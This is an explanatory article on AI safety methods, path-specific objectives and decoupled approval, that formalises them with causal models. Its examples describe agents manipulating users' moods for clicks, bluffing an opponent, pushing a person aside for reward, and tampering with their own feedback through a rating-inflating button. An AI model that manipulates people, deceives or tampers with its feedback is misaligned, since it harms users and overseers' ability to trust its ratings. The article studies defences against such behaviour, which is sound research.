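# Path-specific objectives: AI agents that count their influence only along intended causal paths

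## What does it mean for an agent to ignore some of its own effects?

A path-specific objective is a training objective that counts an AI agent's effects along some causal paths but not others. The idea comes from research on agent incentives, a branch of AI safety that studies which parts of the world an agent would benefit from changing. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) proposed such objectives in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* as a general method for settings where manipulation or deception would raise an agent's reward. They also argued that several earlier safety designs are special cases of the method.

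One of their examples is a content recommender, a system that picks posts for a user and earns reward for each click. It can earn clicks by learning what the user likes and showing more of it, or by showing material that shifts the user's tastes until the user clicks more predictably. For example, *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) suggests that if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict, a recommender may raise its click rate by mixing in posts that stir strong emotions.

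A recommender can earn more reward by changing users' tastes even if its reward function doesn't mention tastes. Suppose a calm user clicks on 50% of apolitical posts and 40% of political ones. A run of political posts makes the user angry, and an angry user clicks on 80% of political posts. A recommender that maximizes clicks will then show political posts. If the user stayed calm, political posts would get fewer clicks than apolitical ones, so their whole advantage comes from the change in the user. The reward function counts only clicks, but it still rewards making people angry because posts affect moods and moods affect clicks.

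Adding a reward term for the right kind of tastes would require someone to specify which tastes those are. A path-specific objective keeps the click reward but changes which effects count toward it. It counts the posts' effects along the direct path to clicks, called a sanctioned path, and leaves out their effects along the path that runs through the user's opinions, called an ignored path. Defining this precisely requires some terms from the study of causation.

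### Causal graphs and counterfactuals

A causal graph is a diagram of variables in which an arrow from X to Y means that X directly affects Y, and no chain of arrows returns to its starting point. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a burglar alarm. A burglar or a small earthquake can set off the alarm, which leads the security company to call. The effects of an outside intervention follow the arrows, so triggering the alarm by hand causes the call but does not cause a burglary. A causal model adds numbers to this structure, such as how likely the alarm is to ring during an earthquake.

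The analysis of incentives uses structural causal models, in which each variable is a fixed function of the variables with arrows into it and a noise term that stands for everything the model leaves out. If $D$ is the posts, $O$ the user's opinion and $U$ the clicks, then $O = f_O(D, \varepsilon_O)$ and $U = f_U(D, O, \varepsilon_U)$. The noise terms $\varepsilon$ are the only source of randomness, so once they have values, everything else does too. It then makes sense to ask what the same user, in the same circumstances, would have done after seeing different posts.

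An intervention, written $do(X = x)$, sets a variable from outside. It replaces the function that normally produces $X$ with the constant $x$ and leaves every other function unchanged. The potential response $Y_x$ is the value that another variable $Y$ takes as a result. In the example, $O_{\text{apolitical}}$ is the opinion the user would hold after a run of apolitical posts.

A nested counterfactual puts one potential response inside another. For example, $U_{O_d}$ is the clicks that would follow if the user saw the actual posts but held the opinion that some other posts $d$ would have produced. Formally, $U_{O_d}(\varepsilon) = U_o(\varepsilon)$, where $o = O_d(\varepsilon)$. Computing it takes two passes through the model with the same noise. The first pass sets the posts to $d$ and records the resulting opinion. The second returns to the actual posts and forces the opinion to the recorded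 value. With the figures above, if the actual posts are political and $d$ is apolitical, the first pass yields a calm user, and the second shows that user political posts and yields a click rate of 40%. Nobody can observe this quantity directly, because no real user sees one set of posts while holding the opinions that a different set would have produced.

Researchers represent an agent with a causal influence diagram, a causal graph in which some variables are marked as the agent's decisions and others as its utility. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can observe when it chooses. Unlike other variables, a decision has no function that determines its value until the agent adopts a policy, a rule that turns observations into choices. The best policy has the highest expected total utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the same formalism to analyze the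 quite different problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

*An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists three sources for the diagram: a standard template for a class of problems, prior knowledge, and an algorithm that learns the structure. Any conclusions we draw about an agent from the diagram depend on its arrows being correct.

### The instrumental control incentive

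An agent has reason to change a variable only if the change would be both useful and possible. An earlier definition by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues did not require the change to be possible. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that under this definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even though no move would bring that about. The definition therefore includes incentives that don't affect what the agent does.

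The instrumental control incentive repairs this. Informally, an agent has one on a variable $X$ when it can gain utility by influencing $X$. In the definition that Everitt and colleagues give in *Agent Incentives*, the incentive exists if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$, some alternative decision $d$ makes the following hold:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}\,] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\,U \mid \mathbf{pa}\,]$$

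Here $\mathbf{pa}$ is what the agent observes when it decides. The right-hand side is the expected utility of the optimal policy. The left-hand side is the expected utility of the same policy when $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its expected utility. In the invented example, the optimal policy shows political posts and scores 80%. If the user's opinion is set to what it would have been after apolitical posts, the same policy scores 40%. The recommender therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinion.

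In an Alignment Forum post, Everitt, Fox and colleagues offer a more intuitive reading. They imagine that the agent has two copies of its decision, one that affects the world only through $X$ and one that affects it through every other channel. The incentive is present when the choice made with the first copy affects the agent's utility.

Calculating these expectations requires the full model, but the diagram alone shows whether an incentive is possible. Everitt, Carey and colleagues prove that a diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if a directed path runs from the decision to a utility variable through $X$. If no path leads from the decision to $X$, then $X$ has the same value whatever the agent does, so $X_d = X$ and the two sides of the definition are equal. If no path leads from $X$ to the utility, then changing $X$ does not change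 the utility, and the two sides are again equal. They prove the other direction by constructing, for any diagram with such a path, a model that has the incentive.

"Admits" here means that a path makes the incentive possible. Whether a given agent has the incentive depends on the numbers. If opinions had no effect on clicks for some population of users, for example, the incentive would be absent despite the arrow between them. The test is useful for safety because a missing path rules out the incentive whatever the numbers are. In the recommender's diagram, two variables lie on a path from the decision to the utility: the clicks, as intended, and the opinions that the posts have influenced. The user's original opinions are not on such a path because they precede the decision, though a recommender would benefit from choosing them if it could.

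A designer can apply this test before training anything, without knowing the agent's inner workings. It assumes only that the agent is good at getting utility. The test gives a yes or no answer and doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. The theorem also covers only one decision by one agent, whereas a recommender makes thousands. An analyst can hold all the other decisions to fixed policies, or treat the whole policy as one big decision, but Everitt, Fox and colleagues warn that fixing the policies fails when other parts of the system adapt. Their example is actor-critic training, in which an actor picks actions and a critic learns to score them by predicting reward. The actor's utility is the critic's score, so a diagram for the actor alone contains no path through the state of the world. The actor still behaves as if it were trying to control that state, because the critic's scores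 track what happens there.

### Delicate state

Most instrumental control incentives are harmless or welcome. A walking robot, for example, should have an incentive to control its balance. Farquhar and colleagues single out the cases that call for a path-specific objective by dividing the state of the environment into a robust part and a delicate part. A delicate state is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence can easily do harm. The bandwidth that a recommender uses is not subtle, since a company can decide what it costs and subtract that from the reward. A state that nobody could harm on purpose would not need protection, even if it were subtle.

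Farquhar and colleagues describe five reasons why a state may be subtle. First, there may be no defensible ranking of its values, or it may be unethical to write one into a machine, as with a person's political views. Second, a ranking may exist that designers cannot be trusted to describe correctly. Third, a well-specified reward may be unenforceable. If the delicate state is the physical implementation of the reward function, an agent that alters it may also delete the penalty for doing so. Fourth, the law may forbid the reward, as it might for an agent that set out to move the market price of an asset. Fifth, designers may leave the state out of the reward because of the design of the larger system. The state might be a performance measure that another agent relies on, or the system might separate roles on purpose, much as judges apply the law without weighing the political consequences.

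A better account of what people want resolves only some of these difficulties. Reward modeling, in which a system learns the reward from human judgments, directly addresses the second reason. It helps much less when an agent can rewrite its own reward function, however accurate that function was initially. In all five cases, choosing a reward that leaves out the delicate state is also not enough, because that state affects other things the reward includes, as the recommender example shows.

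Removing an agent's incentive to influence a delicate state makes the agent safe only if a third condition holds, which is that the state is stable. A state is stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right places but stays shut if someone fumbles with it at random or even uses it as a mallet. They also give an example from computer security. Making a user type a command such as "Delete my_repo" before a deletion prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker, while a secret password would guard against both. Path-specific objectives suit states with protection like the typed command, where accidental harm is unlikely and the danger is deliberate interference.

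It is unclear how many real states fit that description. Farquhar and colleagues hypothesize that political beliefs might, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. This hypothesis could plausibly fail. The content that a user finds most interesting, given their present worldview, might also radicalize them. A recommender that optimized only for the user's interest at that moment would then radicalize them even though its objective didn't reward the change. In Farquhar and colleagues' simulated recommender, users grow more interested in whatever they see, so even random recommendations shift their tastes.

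A single bad outcome from ordinary behavior shows that a state is unstable, but no single outcome can show that a state is stable. A manipulable state is by definition one that some behavior would harm, and an agent could in principle stumble on that behavior without any incentive to look for it. Stability is therefore an empirical question and a matter of degree, so the safety of a path-specific agent is also a matter of degree.

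### Indifference, preservation and inability

An agent might be unable to affect something, might try to keep it unchanged, or might have no reason to influence it. These cases are easy to confuse because the agent would often leave the thing alone in all three, but causal influence diagrams distinguish them.

Inability means that no directed path leads from the decision to $X$. In an example from Carey and colleagues, a lecturer who decides whether to put a lecture online can change how many students attend but not how many fall ill. Inability is the strongest of the three protections, but it is often impractical. To be unable to affect its users' opinions, a recommender would have to show them nothing that might change their minds.

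Preservation means that the agent loses utility when $X$ changes. Several AI safety proposals work roughly this way, penalizing an agent for its impact on the environment. But a penalty that depends on $X$ creates a path from the decision through $X$ to the utility, so by the graphical test the diagram now admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$. A recommender that lost utility for every change in a user's politics could gain by counteracting a persuasive friend or a newspaper article. Acting to keep a state like political opinion fixed is still manipulation.

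Path-specific objectives are meant to make an agent indifferent to its effects on the delicate state. The agent's decision can still affect that state, and may well change it as a side effect, but the agent gets no credit for what it achieves through the change. Following Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's account of intention, Farquhar and colleagues interpret such an agent as not intending to affect the delicate state.

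A small grid of choices illustrates the behavior. An agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1, because the ice cream has mostly melted by then. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, beside a river. An ordinary reward-maximizing agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The person's position is the delicate state, and an agent that scores its options as though the person will stay put gives pushing no extra value, so it takes the long way. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the same agent takes the short way, since the path is now clear. An agent trained to keep the person's position unchanged would have had reason to prevent the fall, but the indifferent agent has no reason to prevent it and would gain nothing by pulling the person out.

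## How is a path-specific objective defined and computed?

To score an action as though the person on the path will stay put, a designer has to separate the action's effects through the person's position from its other effects. Farquhar and colleagues adapted an existing method for this from the general theory of causation and applied it to training agents.

### Pearl's path-specific effect

Birth-control pills are the standard example of a cause that works along two paths. They may raise the risk of thrombosis (blood clots) through a chemical in the blood, and they lower it by preventing pregnancy, which also raises the risk. Weinberger's *Path-Specific Effects* describes the effect along one path roughly as the change in the outcome that would follow if only that path transmitted the change in the cause. The pill's two effects could cancel out in the total even if each were large.

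The formal definition comes from Judea Pearl's *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001). In one of its examples, a drug causes headaches, and patients take aspirin for them, which may change how well the drug works. To measure the drug's effect apart from the extra aspirin, a researcher could give every patient the same dose of aspirin, or could ask what would happen if each patient took the drug with whatever aspirin they would have taken without the drug.

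The two approaches can disagree. Suppose a patient takes aspirin only when on the drug, and the drug works for this patient only alongside aspirin. At a fixed positive dose of aspirin, the drug helps. At the patient's untreated level of aspirin, which is zero, it does nothing. Pearl calls the effect at the untreated level the natural direct effect:

$$\text{NDE} = \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[\,Y_{x^*}]$$

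Here $Y$ is recovery, $Z$ is aspirin, $x$ means taking the drug and $x^*$ means not taking it. The first term is a nested counterfactual, the recovery that would occur if the patient took the drug but took as much aspirin as they would have without it.

This quantity would interest a manufacturer who hopes to eliminate headaches as a side effect of the drug. People would still get headaches for other reasons and take aspirin for them, so the manufacturer needs to remove only the drug's influence on headaches and keep all other influences, rather than imagine a world without headaches. A designer who wants a recommender to ignore its effect on opinions needs to do the same with the recommender's influence on opinions.

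Holding a variable at its untreated value no longer works when the chosen path runs through several variables that also affect the outcome in other ways. Pearl illustrates this with three equations, shown here without their noise terms:

$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x), \qquad y = f_Y(z, w)$$

Suppose we want only the effect that travels from $X$ to $Z$ to $W$ to $Y$. We can't freeze $Z$ or $W$, because the effect has to pass through both. Pearl's solution is to choose the inputs of each function separately. An input that arrives along a chosen arrow takes its new value, and an input that arrives along any other arrow takes the value it would have had under $x^*$. With $z^* = f_Z(x^*)$, the modified model is:

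$$z = f_Z(x), \qquad w = f_W(z, x^*), \qquad y = f_Y(z^*, w)$$

The calculation now uses two values of $Z$, a new one in the equation for $W$ and an old one in the equation for $Y$. The path-specific effect is the total effect of $x$ in this modified model, which is the resulting $y$ minus $Y_{x^*}$. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) describes such a quantity as the result of two hypothetical interventions that may be impossible to carry out together, one for the chosen paths and one for all the others.

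### From an effect to an objective

Pearl wanted to measure an effect along chosen paths, whereas Farquhar and colleagues train an agent to maximize it. They model the agent's task as a Markov decision process, a sequence of steps in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. At step $t$ the agent observes a robust state $S_t$ and a delicate state $Z_t$ and takes an action $A_t$. Their objective for a candidate action $a$ is:

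$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\varepsilon) = \text{SE}_{G'}(a, \bar a;\, \mathcal{U}, \varepsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}$$

On the right, SE is Pearl's path-specific effect, $\mathcal{U}$ is total reward, and $\bar a$ is a default action used as the baseline. $G'$ is the causal graph with some arrows removed, so that only the sanctioned paths carry the effect of the action. $\mathcal{M}$ is the causal model, $\pi$ is a policy for the later steps, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise. The score is the extra reward that $a$ brings compared with $\bar a$ when the difference between the two actions is transmitted only through $G'$.

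A designer with a simulator of the environment can compute this score in six steps:

1. **Choose the delicate variables.** Everything else in the state counts as robust.
2. **Cut the arrows into them.** The designer removes the arrows from the current and later actions into the delicate state, along with the arrows from the robust state into it. The second group matters because an action could otherwise reach the delicate state by a detour. A post might change what a user reads next, for example, and that reading might change the user's opinions. Arrows out of the delicate state stay, so opinions still affect clicks.
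3. **Fix a policy for later steps.** The value of an action depends on what the agent does afterwards, so the designer plugs in the policy that the agent currently expects to follow. Only one decision is then left open, as the theorem on instrumental control incentives requires.
4. **Choose a baseline.** In the definition this is a default action, though a default policy or a default value of the delicate state can take its place.
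5. **Fill in the delicate values.** The designer runs the model forward under the baseline and records the delicate state at every later step.
6. **Score the candidate action.** The designer runs the model again with the same noise and the candidate action. Every function that takes the delicate state as an input receives the recorded values, and this includes the policy that picks the later actions. The score is the sum of the rewards.

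In an invented example, a recommender chooses the first of two posts to show a user, and a fixed policy chooses the second. A calm post earns 0.6 clicks now and leaves the user calm, and a calm user gives 0.5 clicks later. An inflammatory post earns 0.4 clicks now but leaves the user angry, and an angry user gives 0.9 clicks later. The delicate state is the user's mood, and the baseline is the calm post.

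| First post | Clicks now | Clicks later | Ordinary total | Later clicks at the baseline mood | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| Inflaming | 0.4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

An agent that maximizes total clicks shows the inflaming post, because it gets 0.2 more clicks than the calm one. The inflaming post gets 0.2 fewer clicks through its own appeal but 0.4 more through its effect on the user's mood. The path-specific objective leaves out the effect through mood, so an agent with that objective shows the calm post.

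An impact measure, which penalizes changing the user, would also start from the hypothetical mood. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI* (Carey, Fox and Everitt, 2023), a set of tutorial slides, diagrams this method beside a path-specific objective. Both methods work out the preferences a user would have had after safe content. An impact measure compares them with the user's actual preferences and rewards similarity. A path-specific objective scores the actual content by how much a user with the hypothetical preferences would approve of it, without using the actual preferences. In the invented example, a penalty on the angry mood would change the choice only if it were larger than 0.2 clicks, so someone would have to decide how bad the anger is, which the path-specific score doesn't require.

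### Why the incentive disappears

Farquhar and colleagues state the main guarantee as Proposition 1. It has two parts. The first is that the graph $G'$, with the arrows cut as in step 2, admits no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state. The second is that the objective equals

$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}(\varepsilon)$$

up to a constant. This expression is the total reward from action $a$ followed by policy $\pi$, with the delicate state at the values it would have had under $\bar a$. The constant is the expected reward of the baseline, which is the same for every candidate action and so doesn't affect which one scores highest.

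The proof of the first part uses the graphical test for instrumental control incentives, which checks for a directed path from the action through the delicate state to the reward. $G'$ lacks the arrows that would let the action affect the delicate state, either directly or through the robust state, so no such path exists and the incentive is impossible.

For the second part, Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's construction to $G'$. The functions that produce rewards, robust states and later actions may take the delicate state as an input. Since the cut stops the candidate action from influencing that input, Pearl's rule replaces the input with the value it would have under $\bar a$. Steps 5 and 6 then compute total reward in the ordinary way, using these delicate values.

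The agent still acts in the real environment, where all the arrows are intact. This doesn't undermine the guarantee, because a trained agent's incentives depend on the model in which its behavior is optimal. If training on the path-specific objective succeeds, the agent's behavior is optimal in the modified model $G'$, so the designer has to look for its incentives there.

The guarantee also holds for agents that observe only part of the state, as long as the cut blocks the paths to the unobserved delicate variables too. Such an agent can't compute its own score, because the score depends on variables hidden from it, but a designer who knows those variables can.

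The cut also rules out intention, at least under one formal definition. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. The instrumental control incentive has the same graphical condition.

Proposition 1 does not rule out side effects. Suppose the inflaming post in the invented example earned 0.7 clicks now instead of 0.4. Its path-specific total would be 1.2, compared with 1.1 for the calm post, so the agent would choose it and make the user angry, even though the anger adds nothing to that total. In *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, Carey (2024) defines an impact incentive as present on a variable when every optimal policy changes it relative to a baseline policy, on purpose or as a side effect. With the new numbers, the path-specific agent has an impact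 incentive on the user's mood but no instrumental control incentive on it.

### Choosing the baseline

Pearl's definition works with any reference value, but some are more useful for training an agent. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to produce the values for the delicate state. They tried all three in a simulated recommender in which the delicate state is the users' preferences.

| Baseline | Value filled in | What the designer needs | In the simulated recommender |
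|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The delicate state that a trusted default policy would have produced | A simulation of the whole system | Preferences after random recommendations |
| State | The delicate state that a rule predicts from the current state | Knowledge of how the delicate state tends to change | Each user's favorite topic becomes slightly more preferred at every step |
| Fixed value | The delicate state as recorded at some point | A record of the state, and reason to expect little change | Preferences at the start |

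Farquhar and colleagues consider the policy baseline the most principled. It follows Pearl's definition most closely, since it computes what would have happened under a specific alternative course of action. The state baseline predicts the delicate state directly, without considering alternative actions. The fixed value is the crudest, because it assumes that the delicate state would hardly have changed by itself.

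The filled-in value must not depend on the action being scored, whichever baseline the designer picks. Suppose the designer in the invented example filled in the mood that each candidate post would actually produce. Later clicks would return to 0.5 for the calm post and 0.9 for the inflaming one, and the inflaming post would again have the highest score, 1.3. Farquhar and colleagues point out that filling in values from the environment's actual dynamics gives the ordinary objective.

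An indirect dependence causes the same problem. For example, if a designer estimates the user's baseline mood from comments the user writes after seeing the first post, the post affects the comments, which affect the estimate and therefore the score. The agent could then raise its score by choosing posts for the comments they provoke. The baselines in the table avoid this when they use only information from before the action.

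Farquhar and colleagues add that the filled-in value should not depend on the agent's current policy either. Standard proofs that a learning algorithm settles on a good policy assume that the environment stays the same during learning, so they would no longer apply if the filled-in values changed whenever the policy did.

Proposition 1 holds for any baseline that meets these conditions, but the choice of baseline can still change the agent's behavior when the delicate state affects which action is best, as it does for the agent that wants ice cream. In the two-post example, the agent would still choose the calm post if the baseline were an angry user, because later clicks would be 0.9 in both rows and the totals would be 1.5 for the calm post and 1.3 for the other.

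### The barging example

Farquhar and colleagues first tested their method on the ice-cream problem. The agent has three actions, whose results depend on where the person is.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Long way | Reward 1, episode ends | Reward 1, episode ends |
| Short way | Nothing happens | Reward 10, episode ends |
| Barge | Person falls into the river, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

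The ordinary agent barges and then takes the short way, which earns 10. The path-specific agent uses a fixed-value baseline, which treats the person as staying where they currently stand. It therefore scores the short way at zero, even after barging, because the baseline still places the person "on the path" at the next step. So it takes the long way, which earns 1.

In the scoring model, an agent that barged and then took the long way would collect a total of 1, the same as an agent that took the long way immediately. A slight discount on delayed reward, which the framework allows, is enough to make the agent take the long way immediately. The objective removes what the agent would gain by barging but does not penalize barging itself.

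To check whether the behavior is desirable, Farquhar and colleagues also scored the agents with an "oracle" reward that subtracts 11 for barging. A designer could train on the oracle reward directly in a problem this simple, but the paper uses it only for evaluation.

| Agent | Behavior | Ordinary reward | Path-specific reward | Oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | Not applicable | −1 |
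| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, 10% chance of a random action | Adapts to accidents | 1.43 | 1 | 0.9 |

The ordinary agent scores highest on the reward it was given and lowest according to the oracle. The method should produce a low ordinary reward in this case, because the difference between 10 and 1 comes entirely from pushing someone into a river.

The agent in the last row has a 10% chance at each step of acting at random, so it sometimes barges by accident. It then takes the short way, because it resets its baseline to the person's current position at each step. If the baseline had stayed at the person's original position, the agent would have kept treating the path as blocked.

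The reported averages follow if we assume that a random action is equally likely to be either of the two actions that have any effect. The agent then barges in 5% of runs. It earns 1 in a run where it doesn't barge and an average of 9.55 in a run where it does, since it usually takes the short way but occasionally takes the long way by accident. The overall average is $0.95 \times 1 + 0.05 \times 9.55 \approx 1.43$. Subtracting the barging penalty of 11 in 5% of runs leaves about 0.88, which rounds to the reported 0.9. Under the same assumption, an agent that always took the long way after an accident would score only 0.45 by the oracle, so adapting to the accident recovers some of the loss.

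The accident-prone agent earns more ordinary reward than the careful one (1.43 against 1), although neither has an incentive to cause accidents. If a developer trained several path-specific agents and kept the one with the highest ordinary reward, that choice would favor the accident-prone agent and bring back some of the pressure that the training objective removed. To avoid this, the developer would have to use the path-specific score for selection as well.

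### When the delicate state is another agent's choice

The same computation works when the agent should not try to influence someone else's decision. Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, used it to train agents that do not deceive. Their algorithm removes arrows from the graph, fills in policies or natural distributions for the variables that lost an input, and then trains an agent in the resulting model.

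In the first game, a signaler is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak. It chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice, but not the signaler's strength, and decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaler. The signaler gets 2 points if it isn't attacked, plus 1 point if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

Without a safeguard, the signaler learns to defend every time. The opponent attacks only those who retreat, so a weak signaler gets 2 by bluffing and 1 by retreating. Sahbane and colleagues then cut the arrow from the signaler's action to the opponent's decision. The opponent's choice in the training model no longer depends on the signal, so the signaler's two actions differ only by the 1 point for the action that suits its strength. The trained signaler retreats when it is weak, which is the best honest policy.

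The second game shows a drawback of cutting the arrow. The signaler knows a number between 0 and 2 and reports a number to another player, who bets on what the true number is. The signaler usually gains when the bet is right, but in 10% of games it can gain more by inducing a particular wrong bet. Its report affects its reward only through the other player's decision, so with that path cut, every policy scores the same and the agent learns nothing, even though reporting the true number would have served both players well.

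Sahbane and colleagues compared path-specific objectives with shielding, a method that checks each candidate policy for deception and keeps a known safe policy if the check fails. Shielding found the best honest policy in both games, but it needs a safe policy to start from, and it checks every possible setting of the game, which might be infeasible in larger problems. Both games last a single step, and their best policies are easy to work out by hand. The path-specific objective's failure in the second game doesn't depend on the game's small size, though, because the agent has nothing to optimize whenever all of its reward flows through a variable that the designer declares delicate.

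## How does decoupled approval keep an agent from gaining by tampering with its feedback?

If a designer declares an agent's training feedback delicate, all of the agent's reward flows through a delicate variable. Every reward or rating reaches the agent through a channel, such as a sensor, a program or a person's judgment, which the agent may be able to change. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to keep the channel's information while removing the agent's gain from changing the channel. In their method, the agent picks two actions independently, takes one, and is trained on the supervisor's opinion of the other.

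### Feedback that the agent can influence

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by rewarding its actions, and it normally assumes that the reward the agent observes is the true one. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) drops that assumption. It gives the example of a personal assistant that learns from its user's satisfaction. The assistant could raise its ratings by being useful, or by getting the user addicted to games, because an addicted user's wishes are easier to predict and satisfy.

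Their formal model, the corrupt feedback Markov decision process, separates what the agent does from what it asks. In state $s$ the agent takes an action $a$ and also submits a query $k$ to the supervisor, whose true answer is $\delta(s,k)$. The action moves the world to a new state $s'$, and the agent then receives

$$\tilde d = c(s',\, k,\, \delta(s,k))$$

The corruption function $c$ describes any distortion of the answer before it reaches the agent. The state includes the supervisor and the equipment that records the answer, so an action that changes either one can change what the agent receives. The size of the corruption is the difference between $\tilde d$ and $\delta(s,k)$. Designers judge the agent by a true reward, which it never sees.

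In ordinary RL, the query is the action the agent takes, and the answer is that action's immediate reward. Uesato and colleagues replace this reward with approval, a rating of how good an action is overall. They build on Paul Christiano's 2014 proposal for approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly instead of working out for themselves how to reach a goal. The rating already covers an action's later consequences, as far as the overseer can foresee them, so the agent doesn't need to add up future rewards. It can be myopic, maximizing only the approval of its current action.

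A myopic agent has no incentive to tamper with its feedback if the benefit would come several steps later. For example, it gains nothing by walking across a room to reach the device that stores its ratings. But if the device is already within reach and moving it raises the next rating, the agent still gains by moving it.

### Two independent draws

A supervisor could prevent this by rating every proposed action before the agent carries it out. The action would then come too late to affect its own rating. Unfortunately, a person would have to approve each step while the agent waited. Decoupled approval has a similar effect without the wait. Its simplest version adapts policy-gradient training, which adjusts a policy's parameters $\theta$ so that highly rated choices become more likely. Each round has five steps:

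1. The agent observes the state $s$.
2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy $\pi_\theta$ and separately draws a query $k$ from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$, which moves the world to $s'$.
4. The supervisor rates $k$ as something to do in state $s$, and the agent receives this rating as $\tilde d$, along with any corruption that $a$ caused.
5. The algorithm updates the policy according to the rating of $k$:

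$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, \tilde d\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$$

Here $\alpha$ is a step size, and the gradient is the direction in which $k$ becomes more likely. The action $a$ gets neither credit nor blame for the rating. If the agent always asked about the action it was taking, so that $k = a$, the procedure would be ordinary policy-gradient training on approval.

Independent draws can't protect against every kind of corruption. If the channel always reported the same number, for instance, no algorithm could learn anything from it. Uesato and colleagues therefore prove their results for additive query-independent corruption, which shifts every possible rating by the same amount:

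$$c(s', k, d) = d + c_{s'}$$

The shift $c_{s'}$ may depend on the new state, and so on the action that the agent took, but not on the query. The expected update, leaving out the step size, then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\delta(s,k) + c_{s'})\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big] + \mathbb{E}[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\big]$$

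The last term is a product of two separate averages because the shift depends on $a$, the gradient depends on $k$, and the two draws are independent. The second average is $\sum_k \pi_\theta(k \mid s)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s) = \sum_k \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(k \mid s)$, which is always zero because the action probabilities always sum to 1. This leaves the update that the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval. The proof fails if $k = a$, because the shift and the gradient then depend on the same draw and the average no longer factors.

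The result applies to the average update. Corruption still makes individual updates noisier, and a policy whose updates point in the right direction on average can get stuck before it reaches the best behavior. Uesato and colleagues prove that expected updates never lower true approval for a simple policy that mixes two fixed strategies. They do not prove that training a neural network ends at the best policy.

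### The button

A problem with two actions, with numbers from an example by Uesato and colleagues, illustrates the cancellation. The agent can work or press a button. The supervisor's true approval is 1 for working and 0 for pressing, but pressing adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next.

| Action taken | Rating when the query is "work" | Rating when the query is "press" |
|---|---|---|
| Work | 1 | 0 |
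| Press | 11 | 10 |

In ordinary approval training, the query is always about the action the agent takes. The agent therefore gets 1 for working and 10 for pressing, and learns to press. Decoupled training produces all four combinations of action taken and action queried. If the agent presses with probability $p$, the average rating is $1 + 10p$ for queries about working and $10p$ for queries about pressing, so the rating for working is 1 higher on average whatever $p$ is. Even if the agent presses 99% of the time, the averages are 10.9 for "work" and 9.9 for "press", so its expected update makes pressing less likely.

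If $\theta$ is the log-odds of pressing, the expected change in $\theta$ is $\alpha\, p(1-p)$ times the average rating of pressing minus the average rating of working. This is $+9\alpha\, p(1-p)$ for ordinary training and $-\alpha\, p(1-p)$ for decoupled training. The factor $p(1-p)$ makes an agent that almost always presses unlearn the habit very slowly, because it almost never asks about working. Uesato and colleagues ran the decoupled algorithm 100 times from random starting points. In 95 of the runs it preferred the desired action more than 80% of the time, which ordinary approval training never did. They attribute the failures to starting points so unfavorable that the agent explored too little to learn.

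The cancellation depends on the shift being equal for both queries. Suppose that pressing adds 10 only to ratings of pressing. The average rating is then 1 for working and $10p$ for pressing, so training reinforces pressing once $p$ exceeds 0.1. The same arithmetic covers other ways in which the button might distort the ratings:

| Effect of pressing | Average rating of "work" | Average rating of "press" | Working leads when |
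|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 10 to every rating | $1 + 10p$ | $10p$ | Always, by 1 |
| Replaces every rating with 10 | $1 + 9p$ | $10p$ | $p < 1$, by $1 - p$ |
| Reverses the sign of every rating | $1 - 2p$ | $0$ | $p < 0.5$ |
| Adds 10 only to ratings of pressing | $1$ | $10p$ | $p < 0.1$ |

Uesato and colleagues call an action "self-aggrandizing" if it raises ratings specifically for itself, as in the last row. For example, a personal assistant might send its user an article arguing that assistants should send more such articles. The user would then give higher ratings to sending such articles, but not to any other action.

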